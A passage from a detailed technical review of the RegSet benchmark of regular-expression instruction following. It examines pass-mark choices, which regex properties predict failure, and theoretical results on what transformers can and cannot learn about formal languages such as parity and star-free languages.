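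If a perfect score is attainable, it is not obvious why the pass mark should be 90. Finlayson and colleagues describe 100 as somewhat strict by the standards of machine learning, but those standards are conventions unrelated to regexes. A network can also pass at 90 after misreading the regex. For example, `(a|b)*b|a` matches every string that ends in b, and also the string `a`. A network that ignored the final `|a` would be wrong about only that one string out of a thousand or more, and would pass easily. It would fail only at a mark of 100, and only if `a` was in the test. However, a mark of 100 would not distinguish this network from one that guesses.

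The slides also set a slightly stricter pass mark, requiring accuracy above 90%, while the published definition accepts exactly 90%. A regex with 18 correct answers out of 20 would pass only under the published definition.

No single pass mark avoids these difficulties, but the whole distribution is just as easy to report. Plotting perf@k for every k from 0 to 100 gives a falling curve that ends at the share of perfect regexes. Mean accuracy is the average of perf@k over all these marks, or the area under the curve, because a regex with an accuracy of 70% counts towards perf@k at every mark up to 70. The four columns of the results table therefore give this average and three points on the curve.

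Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues recommended such curves for reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They ran five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games and found that scores from only a few runs, the usual practice, could rank two algorithms in the wrong order. They therefore also recommended reporting an interval with every score. Finlayson and colleagues report no intervals and no results from repeated training runs. With 500 regexes, sampling error alone gives the 65.6% a margin of about four points either way, and a second training run might move it further.

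Later work on language models suggests that changing the pass mark often changes which model ranks higher. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, asked models the same questions in several wordings and compared 118 pairs of models whose mean scores were within two points of each other. In 53% of the pairs, the model more likely to succeed on at least one of five wordings was less likely to succeed on all five. Dong, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy*, gave models formal-language tasks with several sub-questions each. On the 24 tasks about regular languages, OpenAI's o3 answered more sub-questions correctly on average than Qwen3-235B (61.9% against 58.4%), but it got every sub-question right on fewer tasks (8 against 10).

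One compromise is to average over the stricter marks only. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, a 2024 paper on repeated attempts at the same problem, averages over marks from 50% to 100%. This would make little difference for RegSet compared with using mean accuracy. If no regex scored below 50%, the averaged score would be the mean accuracy minus 50, divided by 50, so it would rank networks exactly as mean accuracy does. Networks A and B from the invented example would be tied again.

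The full curve distinguishes them, and readers who want a single figure can read perf@90 from it. The curve does not correct for short tests, so it would need to come with the number of strings for each regex, or with separate curves for small and large languages.

### Did the Hard-trained network learn the operators?

The network trained on Hard regexes scored the lowest perf@90 in the table, 11.0%, on the Exploration test. Finlayson and colleagues conclude that its score of 65.6% on the Hard set is not good evidence that it has learned the primitives of the regex language.

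The conclusion is sound if "learned" means that a network can apply the operators in any short regex to any short string. The Exploration regexes use the same letters and operators, and they are simpler on average. The network trained on Exploration passes 89.6% of the same regexes, so the test is not at fault. Mean accuracy also falls, from 97.1% to 66.8%, so the conclusion does not depend on the choice of pass mark.

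The network may still have learned something about the operators, since its mean accuracy of 66.8% is well above chance. Some of its failures may come from kinds of input that were missing from its training. The Hard training set has no strings of fewer than four letters. It also has no regex without a star, because such a regex matches only finitely many strings, and every finite language is star-free. The network might therefore handle unions and repetitions correctly in long strings but be unreliable on a two-letter string or a regex without a star.

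Reporting accuracy separately for matching and non-matching strings would help here. A network that answered "no" to every very short string would fail on small languages for a reason unrelated to the operators. Another check would be to train the network further on a few hundred Exploration examples. If its score rose much faster than the score of a network not trained on Hard, it must have learned something general from the Hard regexes.

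The same reasoning applies to the Exploration-trained network, which passes 89.6% of regexes of the familiar kind but only 23.4% of the Hard ones, with a perfect score on 2.0% of the Hard ones. Finlayson and colleagues draw their conclusion about primitives only for the Hard-trained network. But if 11.0% shows that a good in-distribution score is weak evidence of having learned the operators, so does 23.4%, and the best score in the table needs the same caution.

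## Which expressions were hard, and what the analysis can separate

A perf@90 of 89.6% on the Exploration test means the network learned about 448 of 500 new regexes and failed on about 52. Finlayson and colleagues compared the pass rates of regexes with different properties to find out what makes a regex hard. The largest gap is between languages with few strings and languages with many. But the properties overlap, and the published figures only partly show how much each contributes.

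### Pass rates by property

The percentages in this table are published. The counts are derived from them, assuming 500 test regexes.

| Group | perf@90 | Passed (derived) | Failed (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star-free | 91.9 | 407 of 443 | 36 |
| Not star-free | 71.9 | 41 of 57 | 16 |
| Fewer than 64 matching strings | 95.1 | 406 of 427 | 21 |
| 64 or more matching strings | 57.5 | 42 of 73 | 31 |
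| Fewer than six operators | 95.2 | 297 of 312 | 15 |
| Six operators | 80.3 | 151 of 188 | 37 |

The cut-offs of 64 strings and six operators come from Finlayson and colleagues' conference slides. The group sizes follow from the overall pass rate. If s regexes are star-free, then 0.919 × s + 0.719 × (500 − s) must be about 448, so s is about 443. If the test had 499 scored regexes, as the results at other pass marks suggest, the larger group in each pair has one fewer passing regex, and the number of failures stays the same.

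The pass rate is 20 points lower for languages that are not star-free than for star-free ones, which Finlayson and colleagues attribute to transformers' known difficulty with cyclic counting. Star-free languages, which involve no cyclic counting, still account for 36 of the 52 failures because they are much more common.

The gap for language size is 37.6 points. Mean accuracy also falls as languages get larger, so the difference in test length between small and large languages cannot be the only reason for the gap. Both gaps are measured on small groups (57 regexes that are not star-free and 73 large languages), so sampling error alone gives each a margin of about 12 points either way.

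Finlayson and colleagues describe the effect of operator count as slight, which is true for mean accuracy but not for perf@90. The perf@90 gap is 14.9 points, nearly as large as the gap for star-free languages, and regexes with six operators account for 37 of the 52 failures.

### Unseen sub-expressions and Simpson's paradox

A regex consists of smaller regexes. For example, `(a|bba)*` contains `a|bba`, which contains `bba`. Bogin, Gupta and Berant proposed in 2022 that networks fail on new combinations when the combinations contain local structures missing from training. To test this, Finlayson and colleagues checked which test regexes had a sub-expression that occurs in no training regex. The pass rate was 95.9% for regexes without such a sub-expression and 87.5% for those with one, which seems to support the idea.

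The gap disappeared, and even reversed, when they compared only regexes with the same number of operators. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference between two groups vanishes or changes direction once each group is divided into comparable parts. Longer regexes are harder and also more likely to contain something unseen, which can produce a gap.

| Invented example | Nothing unseen | Something unseen |
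|---|---|---|
| Four operators | 190 of 200 pass (95%) | 48 of 50 pass (96%) |
| Six operators | 39 of 50 pass (78%) | 160 of 200 pass (80%) |
| Together | 229 of 250 pass (91.6%) | 208 of 250 pass (83.2%) |

In both rows, the regexes with unseen parts do slightly better than the others, but overall they do 8.4 points worse because most of them have six operators, while most of the others have four.

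Finlayson and colleagues conclude that unseen sub-expressions do not make regexes hard. They suggest that generalising to them may be easy in a language with so few symbols and operators.

The published figures for this property are inconsistent, however. If 33.4% of the test regexes have an unseen sub-expression, as the paper states, and the pass rates are 87.5% for those regexes and 95.9% for the rest, the overall pass rate should be 93.1%, not the reported 89.6%. If 33.4% is instead the share without an unseen sub-expression, the overall rate should be 90.3%, which still doesn't match. The pass rates fit the total only if about three quarters of the test regexes have an unseen sub-expression, for example if 330 of 377 regexes with one pass and 118 of 123 without one pass.

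A change in the definition could be responsible. The slides count the whole regex among the sub-expressions of `(a|bba)*`. Under that definition, every test regex with six operators would be unseen, because it is not in the training set and is too long to be part of a training regex. But the published plot shows a "seen" group at six operators, so its analysis must have used a narrower definition. The plot also reports mean accuracy, and there is no perf@90 for each operator count. The conclusion is plausible, but its exact numbers need checking against the data.

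### Execution states and ambiguity

The number of execution states depends on the string as well as the regex, so perf@90 can't be calculated for it. Finlayson and colleagues instead grouped the test pairs by this number, left out groups with fewer than 100 pairs, and found that accuracy falls as strings visit more states. They chose the measure to reflect how much space the task requires, and took the result to suggest that the network does worse when it has to keep track of more of what came before.

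Execution states are an imperfect measure of memory, because a DFA only has to store its current state, however many it has visited. The regex `abba` matches a single string, and reading that string takes the minimal DFA through five states, counting the start state. That is enough to pass the Hard filter, although checking the string only requires comparing four letters. Longer strings can also take the DFA through more states, and most of the test strings come from large languages. The falling curve may therefore partly reflect string length or language size.

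They also tried a measure they call ambiguity, which depends on how the regex is written. It counts how many parts of the regex a letter could belong to while someone reads the string. With the regex `a|ab|abb` and the string `abb`, the first `a` could belong to any of the three alternatives, so the left-to-right count is three. From right to left, the last `b` could belong to only two of them, so the count is two. Ambiguity is the lower of these counts, which is two.

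Ambiguity was meant as the counterpart of execution states for a reader who works directly from the regex without first building the minimal DFA. It had no significant effect on difficulty. This suggests that the structure of the language matters more than the number of ways to read the expression, although Finlayson and colleagues publish no figures for ambiguity, and RegSet contains only the shortest regex for each language, which probably limits how much ambiguity can vary.

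### A regex whose hard strings are all non-matches

The Hard filter left 16 regexes in the Exploration test, with a mean accuracy of 72.2% on the strings that passed. Finlayson and colleagues list the eight lowest-scoring regexes, which range from 34% to 72%. These eight average 55%, so the other eight must average about 89%.

One of the eight is `b|(b(a|b))*`, with an accuracy of 72%. It matches the single letter `b` and every string made of the pairs `ba` and `bb`, including the empty string. Apart from `b`, every matching string has an even number of letters and a `b` in every odd position. Its minimal DFA has five states.

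| State | Read so far | Accepts? | Next on a | Next on b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | nothing | yes | Dead | One |
| One | only `b` | yes | Pairs | Pairs |
| Pairs | one or more complete pairs | yes | Dead | Half |
| Half | complete pairs, then a b | no | Pairs | Pairs |
| Dead | an a in an odd position | no | Dead | Dead |

Start and Pairs both accept, but the machine needs both because reading a `b` from Start gives the string `b`, which matches, while reading one from Pairs leaves an incomplete pair, which does not. The language is not star-free, because reading a `b` moves the machine from Pairs to Half and from Half to Pairs. It is also large, with 256 matching strings of up to 15 letters. There are 2<sup>k</sup> strings made of k pairs, and at most seven pairs fit into 15 letters, which gives 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 128 = 255 strings, plus `b`.

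The filter requires more than four distinct execution states, so a string of this regex must visit all five to pass. One of the five is Dead, which a matching string can never reach, so every string that passes the filter is a non-match. For example, `babb` matches and visits only the other four states, going through Start, One, Pairs, Half and Pairs. `babba` adds an a, which leads to Dead, so it passes the filter but does not match.

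The same holds for `b((b|a)a)*a`, as already shown, and for three others of the eight. The minimal DFAs of those three also have four live states and one dead state.

| Regex | Accuracy on filtered strings (%) | Non-matches wrongly accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| `aa(a(a\|b))*\|a` | 44 | 56 |
| `(b(b\|ab))*a*` | 50 | 50 |
| `(b(a*aa\|b))*` | 60 | 40 |
| `b((b\|a)a)*a` | 62 | 38 |
| `b\|(b(a\|b))*` | 72 | 28 |

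For these five regexes, the filter selects on the label as well as on the number of states. The scores therefore measure only how often the network rejects a string that follows the pattern for a while and then breaks it, not whether it recognises long matching strings.

For the lowest-scoring regex, `b|(a|(a|b)b)*`, the strings that pass the filter include both matches, such as `bbbba`, and non-matches, such as `bbba`. Apart from `b` itself, a string matches exactly when it begins with an even number of b's, including zero. If the test strings were split evenly between matches and non-matches before filtering, about four fifths of those that pass are non-matches, so always answering "yes" would score about 20% and always answering "no" about 80%. The network scored 34%. Under the same assumption, even if it got every matching string wrong, more than two thirds of its errors would be non-matches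 that it accepted.

One possible explanation is how RegSet samples its training strings. Most random non-matches break the pattern within a few letters, so a string that starts correctly is usually a match. A network trained on such strings could learn to accept any string with a correct beginning. It would then fail on late errors because it had rarely seen them, even if it had enough memory to detect them. Finlayson and colleagues did not test this, but one of their results is consistent with it. On the Hard test set, the network trained on Hard strings, which include many late errors, has a mean accuracy of 88.9%, compared with 77.2% for the network trained on Exploration strings. However, the Hard training regexes are also more similar to the test regexes, which could also explain the higher accuracy.

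It is unclear how the full Hard set treats such regexes, and the README in the Allen Institute for AI's repository does not mention balancing the labels. The labels for the five regexes in the table cannot be balanced, because no matching string passes the filter. The script that generates the set could only leave such regexes out or keep them with a single label.

A baseline that always answers "no" would show how much of the Hard score a model could get without reading the regex. The published baseline can't show this, because random guessing scores about 50% whatever the mix of labels. Always answering "no" might also account for some of the perfect scores on 15.2% of Hard regexes, which Finlayson and colleagues attribute to properties they had not considered.

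### How far the properties overlap

Comparing star-free languages with the rest partly compares finite languages with infinite ones, because all finite languages are star-free. For many finite languages, a network can reject most non-matches by length alone. A fairer comparison would include only infinite languages.

Size could in principle explain the whole gap between star-free languages and the rest. Suppose that every small language had a 95.1% chance of passing and every large one a 57.5% chance, whether or not it was star-free. The 57 languages that are not star-free would then have their observed pass rate of 71.9% if 35 of them were large. The published data show only that at least 16 are large, because 16 passed the Hard filter. If the true number is 16, size would lower their pass rate only to about 85%, leaving 13 points to be explained by cyclic counting or something else.

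Cyclic counting alone does not explain why large languages failed more often. If it were all that mattered, and all 57 languages that are not star-free were large, the other 16 large languages would be star-free and pass 91.9% of the time, giving large languages a pass rate of 76%. The actual rate is 57.5%. At least 15 of the 31 large languages that failed must be star-free, because only 16 languages that are not star-free failed. Operator count does not explain the gap either, because even a group of only six-operator regexes would have an expected pass rate of 80.3%.

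Language size is therefore the most likely of the three properties to have an effect that neither of the others can explain alone. Yet size cannot be the direct cause of difficulty, because `(a|b)*a` matches 32,767 strings of up to 15 letters, and checking a string against it only requires looking at the last letter. Something else must usually make large languages hard, such as having fewer strings that a network can reject by length or by their first letters. Finlayson and colleagues explain the same gap differently, treating size as a measure of how imprecise an instruction is.

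Finlayson and colleagues controlled for operator count only when they examined sub-expressions, where the control removed the effect. They did not report comparisons between star-free languages and others of the same size, or between small and large languages with the same number of operators. Anyone with the released data and the network's answers could make these comparisons, but some groups would be very small because the 57 languages that are not star-free would have to be divided by both size and operator count.

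### Regression and its limits

Researchers often use regression to compare several overlapping properties at once. Borenstein, Svete and colleagues (2024) did so on a much larger scale for a related task in *What Languages are Easy to Language-Model?*. They generated 2,100 random probabilistic automata, which have a probability for each transition and for stopping, so they can generate strings as well as recognise them. They sampled 20,000 strings from each automaton and trained about 15,000 small language models, both transformers and recurrent networks, to reproduce the probabilities without a description of the automaton.

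The error measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the automaton's distribution p and the model's distribution q:

`KL(p, q) = sum over all strings y of p(y) × log(p(y) / q(y))`

The error is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the model gives too little probability to strings that the automaton often produces. Borenstein and colleagues entered the number of states, symbols and transitions, the expected string length, the entropy and several other properties into one linear regression. Each coefficient estimates how the error changes with one property while the others stay the same.

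Expected string length and the rank of the automaton strongly predicted the error for both kinds of network. The rank is roughly the number of states whose next-symbol predictions cannot be obtained by combining those of other states. For recurrent networks, the number of states also had a significant effect, but the numbers of symbols and transitions had no significant effect after the other properties were included in the statistical model.

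A regression of this kind on RegSet would improve on separate comparisons, but it would have only 52 failures to analyse. Regression can also adjust only for measured properties, and its estimates are unstable when two properties nearly always occur together. Even the properties Borenstein and colleagues used are linked by definition, since an automaton's rank cannot exceed its number of states.

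The amount of relevant training data can also distort such comparisons, since a structure can look hard only because it is rare in the data. In *Benchmarking Compositionality with Formal Languages*, Valvoda, Saphra and colleagues (2022) trained networks on random finite-state transducers, which are automata that write an output as they read. The networks learned a transducer either completely or not at all. The most important factor was how often the training data used each transition, with a soft limit of learnability at 400 examples per transition.

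### Changing one property at a time

In *Causally Evaluating the Learnability of Formal Language Tasks*, Snæbjarnarson, Svete and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of directly setting how often a structure occurs. One of their automata combines an easy task with a hard one. A string that starts with a may contain only a's, while a string that starts with b must contain an odd number of b's, which requires cyclic counting. A probability at the start determines how often the automaton takes each branch.

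Changing this probability changes how many examples of cyclic counting the network sees, but also the average string length and the overall distribution the network has to learn. If a network does badly when such examples are rare, the cause could be too few examples, the different string lengths or the difficulty of counting.

Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared two procedures. In the correlational one, they generated many automata, drew a training corpus from each, trained a network on it, and related the network's error to how often the structure happened to occur. In the causal one, they made the corpus contain the structure a chosen number of times, whatever the automaton would normally produce. With M for the error, D for the corpus and P for the required property, the two procedures estimate different averages:

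`correlational: E[M | D has P]`

`causal: E[M | do(D has P)]`

Sorting corpora by how often the letter c occurs compares different automata, because corpora with few occurrences come mainly from automata that rarely produce c. These automata may be unusual in other ways. The intervention uses the same range of automata at every count.

Generating such corpora by trial and error would take far too long, because the chance of hitting an exact count falls exponentially as that count moves away from the natural one. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues instead replace the probability on each transition with a list, in which position n holds the probability of having met the target structure n times. A target transition with probability 0.4 becomes `(0, 0.4, 0)`, and an ordinary one with probability 0.5 becomes `(0.5, 0, 0)`. Taking one after the other gives `(0, 0.2, 0)`, meaning a probability of 0.2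 and one occurrence. The general rule for combining lists v and u is

`(v × u)[n] = v[0]u[n] + v[1]u[n−1] + ... + v[n]u[0]`

except that the last position collects all higher counts. Adding up the lists for every path gives the probability of each possible count in a string. The program uses these probabilities to divide the required total among the strings, and then generates each string letter by letter, adjusting the odds at every step to the number of occurrences still needed.

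In the experiment with the two-branch automaton, the causal and correlational curves differed for both transformers and LSTMs, a type of recurrent network. The causal procedure also confirmed a known difference between the two architectures. As examples of cyclic counting became more frequent, the LSTM's error in the state for an odd number of b's fell to about a tenth of the transformer's, which levelled off.

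The clearest reversal came from random automata with 50 states and ten symbols. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues generated 952 of them for the correlational procedure and intervened on 97. When they set the number of occurrences of a symbol directly, the error on that symbol fell as the number grew. In the correlational data, the error rose until around 250 occurrences and then fell. It rose at first because the automata that naturally produce few occurrences of a symbol are easier to learn. Someone with only the correlational data might wrongly conclude that a few extra examples do harm.

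The gap also appeared when they kept the states and transitions of a single 40-state automaton fixed and varied only the probabilities. The correlational and causal errors differed by a factor of about ten at some states with few occurrences, while at others the two curves ran nearly parallel. A single correction for the whole automaton would therefore not have removed the problem.

These networks were small, all with 128,000 parameters, and Snæbjarnarson and colleagues present them as a demonstration of the method, not a full study of either architecture. Each network learned one automaton from examples, without being given a regex. The results show that a correlation across randomly sampled automata can point in the wrong direction, but they do not show which of RegSet's gaps are spurious.

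### A matched pair for RegSet

The 2026 method changes the training corpus and keeps the automaton fixed. Whether a language is star-free is part of the task, so an experimenter cannot change it without changing the language. The closest equivalent for RegSet would be to compare pairs of regexes that differ in this property but match in the others.

`(ab|ba)*` and `(aa|bb)*` are such a pair. Both have four operators in the same arrangement, match 255 strings of up to 15 letters, and have a minimal DFA with four states, one of them dead. But only `(ab|ba)*` is star-free, because no string makes live states in its DFA change places. In the DFA for `(aa|bb)*`, the letter `a` swaps the starting state with the state reached after one `a`.

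The test strings can also be paired. Changing every second letter of a string, from a to b or from b to a, turns `abba`, which matches `(ab|ba)*`, into `aabb`, which matches `(aa|bb)*`. The same change turns any non-match of the first regex into a non-match of the second, and the two machines pass through corresponding states. The strings in each pair therefore have the same length, label and number of execution states.

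If a network did consistently worse on the second member of many such pairs, language size, operator count and execution states could not explain the difference. The repeated letters in `aa` and `bb` still could, if they are harder for the network to process. Testing it on `aa|bb` and `ab|ba` would help check this, since both languages are finite and neither requires cyclic counting.

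## Why languages that need cyclic counting are hard for transformers

RegSet's network learned 91.9% of the new star-free languages but only 71.9% of the new languages that weren't star-free. It may have misread the regexes it failed on, or it may have read them correctly but been unable to keep track of whether a count was odd or even. Experiments that train a network on a single language help distinguish these explanations, because the network is given no regex to misread.

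### One network for each language

In 2020, Bhattamishra and colleagues trained small transformers and LSTMs to predict, after each letter of a string, which letters could come next. The transformers, unlike the LSTMs, did well on only some of the regular languages. Whether they learned `(aa)*` depended on how the researchers encoded the position of each letter.

Some star-free languages were also too hard, including `(a(ab)*b)*`, which describes correctly nested brackets up to two deep if `a` opens a bracket and `b` closes it. Bhattamishra and colleagues argued that their transformers could not even represent this language without position information. Attention takes an average over the letters read so far, and if these are all a's, the average is the same after one `a` as after two. Yang, Chiang and Angluin point to later work with a simple remedy, putting a marker at the start of the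 string. With the marker, the share of a's is one half after the first `a` and two thirds after the second.

Butoi and colleagues trained networks to give one yes-or-no answer for each whole string, as in RegSet. Each network had five layers and about 64,000 parameters. It was trained on 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols and tested on strings of up to 500. The table shows the percentage accuracy of the best of 40 networks. Guessing would score about 50.

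| Language | Cyclic counting? | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| First letter is `a` | no | 100 | 100 |
| Even number of changes between `a` and `b` | no | 100 | 100 |
| `(ab)*` | no | 86 | 100 |
| Two kinds of brackets, up to three deep | no | 82 | 98 |
| Sums modulo 5 with their answers | yes | 88 | 100 |
| Odd number of a's (parity) | yes | 60 | 100 |

A network can recognise the second language without cyclic counting by comparing only the first and last letters, which are the same exactly when the string changes letter an even number of times. Cyclic counting is not the only thing that makes a language hard for a transformer. Parity was by far the hardest of the six, but `(ab)*` and the brackets also caused errors, mostly on non-matches that were one or two edits away from a match.

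An LSTM can solve parity by storing one bit and flipping it at each `a`. Recurrent networks can also handle much larger automata. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (Pert, Alrajeh and Russo, 2025) trained them on 27 tasks about infinite sequences, encoded as finite strings of up to 64 symbols. On 25 of the tasks, accuracy on strings of 65 to 512 symbols was at least 98%. On the other two, accuracy was perfect on the shorter of these strings but fell to chance somewhere beyond 300 symbols, so even a perfect score at several times the training length does not prove that a network has learned the language.

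### Parity and hard attention

A transformer processes all positions in parallel, through a fixed number of layers, and has no memory that it updates letter by letter. In each layer, attention heads score the positions and pass on information from them. Real transformers use soft attention, in which a head takes a weighted average over the positions. Some proofs simplify this to hard attention, in which a head takes information only from the position with the highest score.

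Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that no transformer with hard attention can compute parity for strings of every length. The proof starts by fixing a few letters of the string so that they get the highest attention scores in the first layer. The heads then attend to these letters and ignore most of the others, so each head's output depends on only a few letters that can still vary. The proof then removes the first layer and repeats the argument for the next one. After the last layer, the answer depends on at most a fixed number of letters, however long the string is.

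Most of the string is still free at that point. If it has more than c free letters, at least one of them has no effect on the network's answer. Changing that letter from `b` to `a` changes the parity, so the network must be wrong either before or after the change.

The theorem assumes hard attention and a fixed number of layers and heads, but nothing about the weights or activation functions. The proof also works if some letters are fixed from the start, so putting the regex `(b|ab*a)*` in front of the string would not remove the limit.

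The argument fails for a language such as `a*`, because a single `b` is enough to exclude a string. An attention head can detect a `b`, and the network can then reject the string. Parity differs from `a*` in its sensitivity, which is the number of letters in a string that would each change the label if replaced. In parity, replacing any one letter changes the label.

### Parity and soft attention

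With soft attention, a single letter always has some influence, but that influence weakens as the string grows. Suppose a head gives equal weight to all letters and so computes the share of a's. With 10 letters, the share is 0.5 for five a's and 0.6 for six. With 500 letters, it is 0.500 for 250 a's and 0.502 for 251, and the network must still give opposite answers for the two strings.

Hahn proved a general version of this. In a fixed transformer with smooth operations, replacing one letter changes the final activation by at most

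`K / n`

where K depends on the weights. If the prediction also depends smoothly on that activation, the network's predictions after an even and an odd number of a's become more and more alike. Its cross-entropy, which measures how little probability it gives to the correct next symbol, approaches that of a network that ignores the string.

This limits a network's confidence but not its accuracy, since a network that always gave the correct answer a probability of 50.1% would never be wrong. *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) constructs a soft-attention transformer that computes parity, although Hahn's two theorems could easily give the impression that no transformer can.

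### The star-free theorem

Yang, Chiang and Angluin showed that transformers with hard attention, strict masking and no position embeddings can recognise all star-free languages and no others. Strict masking means that each position can attend only to positions on one side of it and never to itself. Position embeddings are the numbers that normally tell a transformer where each letter stands.

Two transformer layers are enough to recognise `(ab)*`. In the first layer, each position attends to the previous letter and sets a flag if that letter is the same as its own. The first position has no previous letter, so it sets a flag if its own letter is `b`. In the second layer, the last position checks for flags. The network accepts the string if there are none and the last letter is `b`.

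The same design fails on `(aa)*`. In a string of a's, all positions start identical. After one layer the first position differs from the rest, because it has nothing to attend to. After two layers the second position differs as well, and after k layers only the first k positions can have distinct values. A network with k layers therefore gives the same answer for k + 1 a's as for k + 2, although `(aa)*` matches only the string with an even number of a's.

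Small changes to the assumptions give different classes of languages.

| Variant of masked hard attention | Languages recognised | `(ab)*` | `(aa)*` | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict masking, no position embeddings | star-free | yes | no | no |
| Positions may attend to themselves | star-free, and doubling a letter never changes the label | no | no | no |
| Strict masking, periodic position embeddings | regular, and computable by constant-depth circuits of polynomial size | yes | yes | no |

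Periodic position embeddings help with `(aa)*` because they can mark each position as odd or even. The network then only has to check that there is no `b` and that the last position is even. The embeddings do not help with parity, which depends on the number of a's rather than their positions.

This distinction matters for RegSet because its non-star-free languages can be of either kind. The regex `b|(b(a|b))*`, one of the eight with the lowest scores, matches `b` and all strings of even length with a `b` in every odd position. A network that can identify odd positions could check this without counting any letters. Comparing star-free languages with the rest therefore groups together tasks that are very different for a transformer.

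None of these results applies directly to RegSet's network, which uses soft attention and lets positions attend to both sides of the input. Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) surveyed many such theorems in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* and traced seemingly contradictory results to their different assumptions.

### What training finds

Even if a transformer can compute parity, training may not find the weights that do so. Butoi and colleagues cite Hahn and Rofin (2024) for the point that the bias of training can make far fewer problems solvable than theorems about representation suggest. Hahn and Rofin's explanation is again sensitivity. If a transformer's answer depends on many individual letters, its weights are at an isolated point in the space of possible weights, and a slight change to them ruins its answers on long strings. Training changes the weights in small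 steps, so it is unlikely to find such a point and stay there.

This fits Hahn's bound, since a network computing parity has to amplify differences of size 1/n, which also amplifies small errors in the weights. It also explains why Butoi and colleagues' transformers did well on the first two languages in their table, where the label depends on only one or two letters.

### Which languages extend to longer strings

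A network can learn a language perfectly on strings up to the training length and fail on longer ones. Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, determined which regular languages should cause this failure in transformers. They built on C-RASP, a small programming language that describes what transformers can do by counting. A C-RASP program can count the positions so far that meet a condition, add or subtract such counts, and compare the result with a fixed number. Huang and colleagues (2025) had shown that, under an idealised form of training, transformers generalise to longer strings on every language C-RASP can express.

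For `(ab)*`, a program can subtract the number of b's so far from the number of a's so far at each position. In a matching string, the difference is always 0 or 1 and ends at 0. The program counts the positions where the difference has any other value, and accepts the string if there are none and the final difference is 0.

`(ab|bbaa)*` is in C-RASP but the similar-looking `(ab|aabb)*` is not, although both are star-free. As a C-RASP program reads the block `bbaa`, the number of `a`s minus the number of `b`s goes from 0 to −1, −2, −1 and back to 0. This difference is −1 after both `b` and `bba`, but the program can tell them apart by counting the positions so far where the difference is −1 and subtracting twice the number where it is −2. The result is 1 after `b` and 0 after `bba`.

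Counting how often each difference between the number of `a`s and the number of `b`s occurs is not enough to recognise `(ab|aabb)*`. The prefixes `aabba` and `abaab` pass through the differences 0, 1 and 2 equally often and both end at 1, but only `aabba` can continue with `abb`. Yang, Veseli and colleagues proved that their test for membership in C-RASP is exact, so no other way of counting in C-RASP would work either.

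They divide the regular languages into nested classes, each of which contains the one above it in this table.

| Class | Example not in the class above | Generalises to longer strings? |
|---|---|---|
| The automaton never returns to a state it has left | `a*b` | yes |
| Regular languages in C-RASP | `(ab)*` | yes |
| Star-free languages | `(ab\|aabb)*` | no, unless in C-RASP |
| All regular languages | `(aa)*`, parity | no, unless in C-RASP |

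To test the prediction, they trained transformers on 125 languages, one at a time, with strings of up to 50 letters. The networks had to name the automaton's state after each letter. They were then tested on strings of up to 500 letters. On languages in C-RASP, accuracy stayed nearly perfect far beyond 50 letters. On the others it collapsed, usually soon after 50, even though these networks had made no mistakes on new strings of the training lengths. Ten times as much training data did not change the pattern.

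Which languages fall outside C-RASP depends on the setup. Yang, Veseli and colleagues used no position encodings, and they placed a separator after each letter so that a network could not just read off the most recent letter. Under these conditions, even `(a|b)*b`, which only requires checking the last letter, is outside C-RASP. Position encodings would change the class, but the researchers leave that case to future work.

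Li and Cotterell were more pessimistic in 2025, concluding that transformers fail to generalise to longer strings on all languages outside the first class in the table. Yang, Veseli and colleagues suspect that the results differ because Li and Cotterell tested only three languages from the second class. Li and Cotterell also trained their networks to label whole strings as matches or non-matches, which is closer to RegSet than naming the state after every letter is.

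### Writing out the states

All these limits apply to a transformer that answers immediately. If it may write out intermediate steps first, it can handle `(aa)*` by recording the automaton's state after each letter. For `aaaa`, it would write Odd, Even, Odd, Even and then accept. Each new state depends only on the last state written and the next letter, so a small table is enough to determine it. Longer strings take more steps, but the work per step stays the same. The written states serve as the memory that an LSTM has built in.

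Yang, Chiang and Angluin recount proofs by Pérez and colleagues and by Merrill and Sabharwal that transformers which write a polynomial number of intermediate steps can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, a class far larger than the regular languages. The proofs assume a form of hard attention that averages over tied positions. They cover only what a transformer can represent, so a trained network could still miscount on a long string.

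RegSet's network had to answer without intermediate steps. Writing them would have made the counting easier, but the network would still have had to derive the states and the transition table from an unfamiliar regex.

### What the theorems predict for 15 letters

RegSet's strings have at most 15 letters, but most of the theorems concern strings of unbounded length. Cutting a language off at 15 letters makes it finite and therefore star-free. By the theorem of Yang, Chiang and Angluin, for any given regex, including `(aa)*` and one for parity, some masked hard-attention transformer labels all RegSet strings correctly, although it may need many layers.

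Hahn's proof also says very little about short strings. Each time it removes a layer, the number of letters that can affect the answer rises from c to

`c × (2^c × k × H + 1)`

where H is the number of heads and k is a whole number that the proof requires to be large. Even with the smallest conceivable values, k = 1 and H = 1, the bound goes from 1 to 3, then to 27, and after three layers to about 3.6 billion. The proof guarantees an error only on strings with more free letters than that. Real networks fail much earlier, but the theorem does not predict where.

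A transformer can process a string with fewer layers than the string has letters. Each letter has a table that gives the automaton's next state for every current state. A network can combine the tables of neighbouring letters into tables for pairs, then for groups of four, and so on, so four rounds are enough for 16 letters. This is why, as Yang, Veseli and colleagues note, transformers can express every regular language if their number of layers grows with the logarithm of the string's length.

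RegSet's results show that cyclic counting is not an absolute barrier for strings of this length. None of the Hard languages is star-free, yet the network trained on Hard regexes passed about two thirds of the new ones, and shortcuts probably do not explain all of those passes. Theories of length generalisation do not predict failure here, because the training and test strings have the same range of lengths.

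A more plausible cause is that sensitive functions are hard to learn. Training can favour simpler rules on short strings too, particularly with only 20 examples per regex. The theorems give a reason to suspect the architecture when a network fails on such a language, but they can't prove that it is responsible.

### A control without the regex

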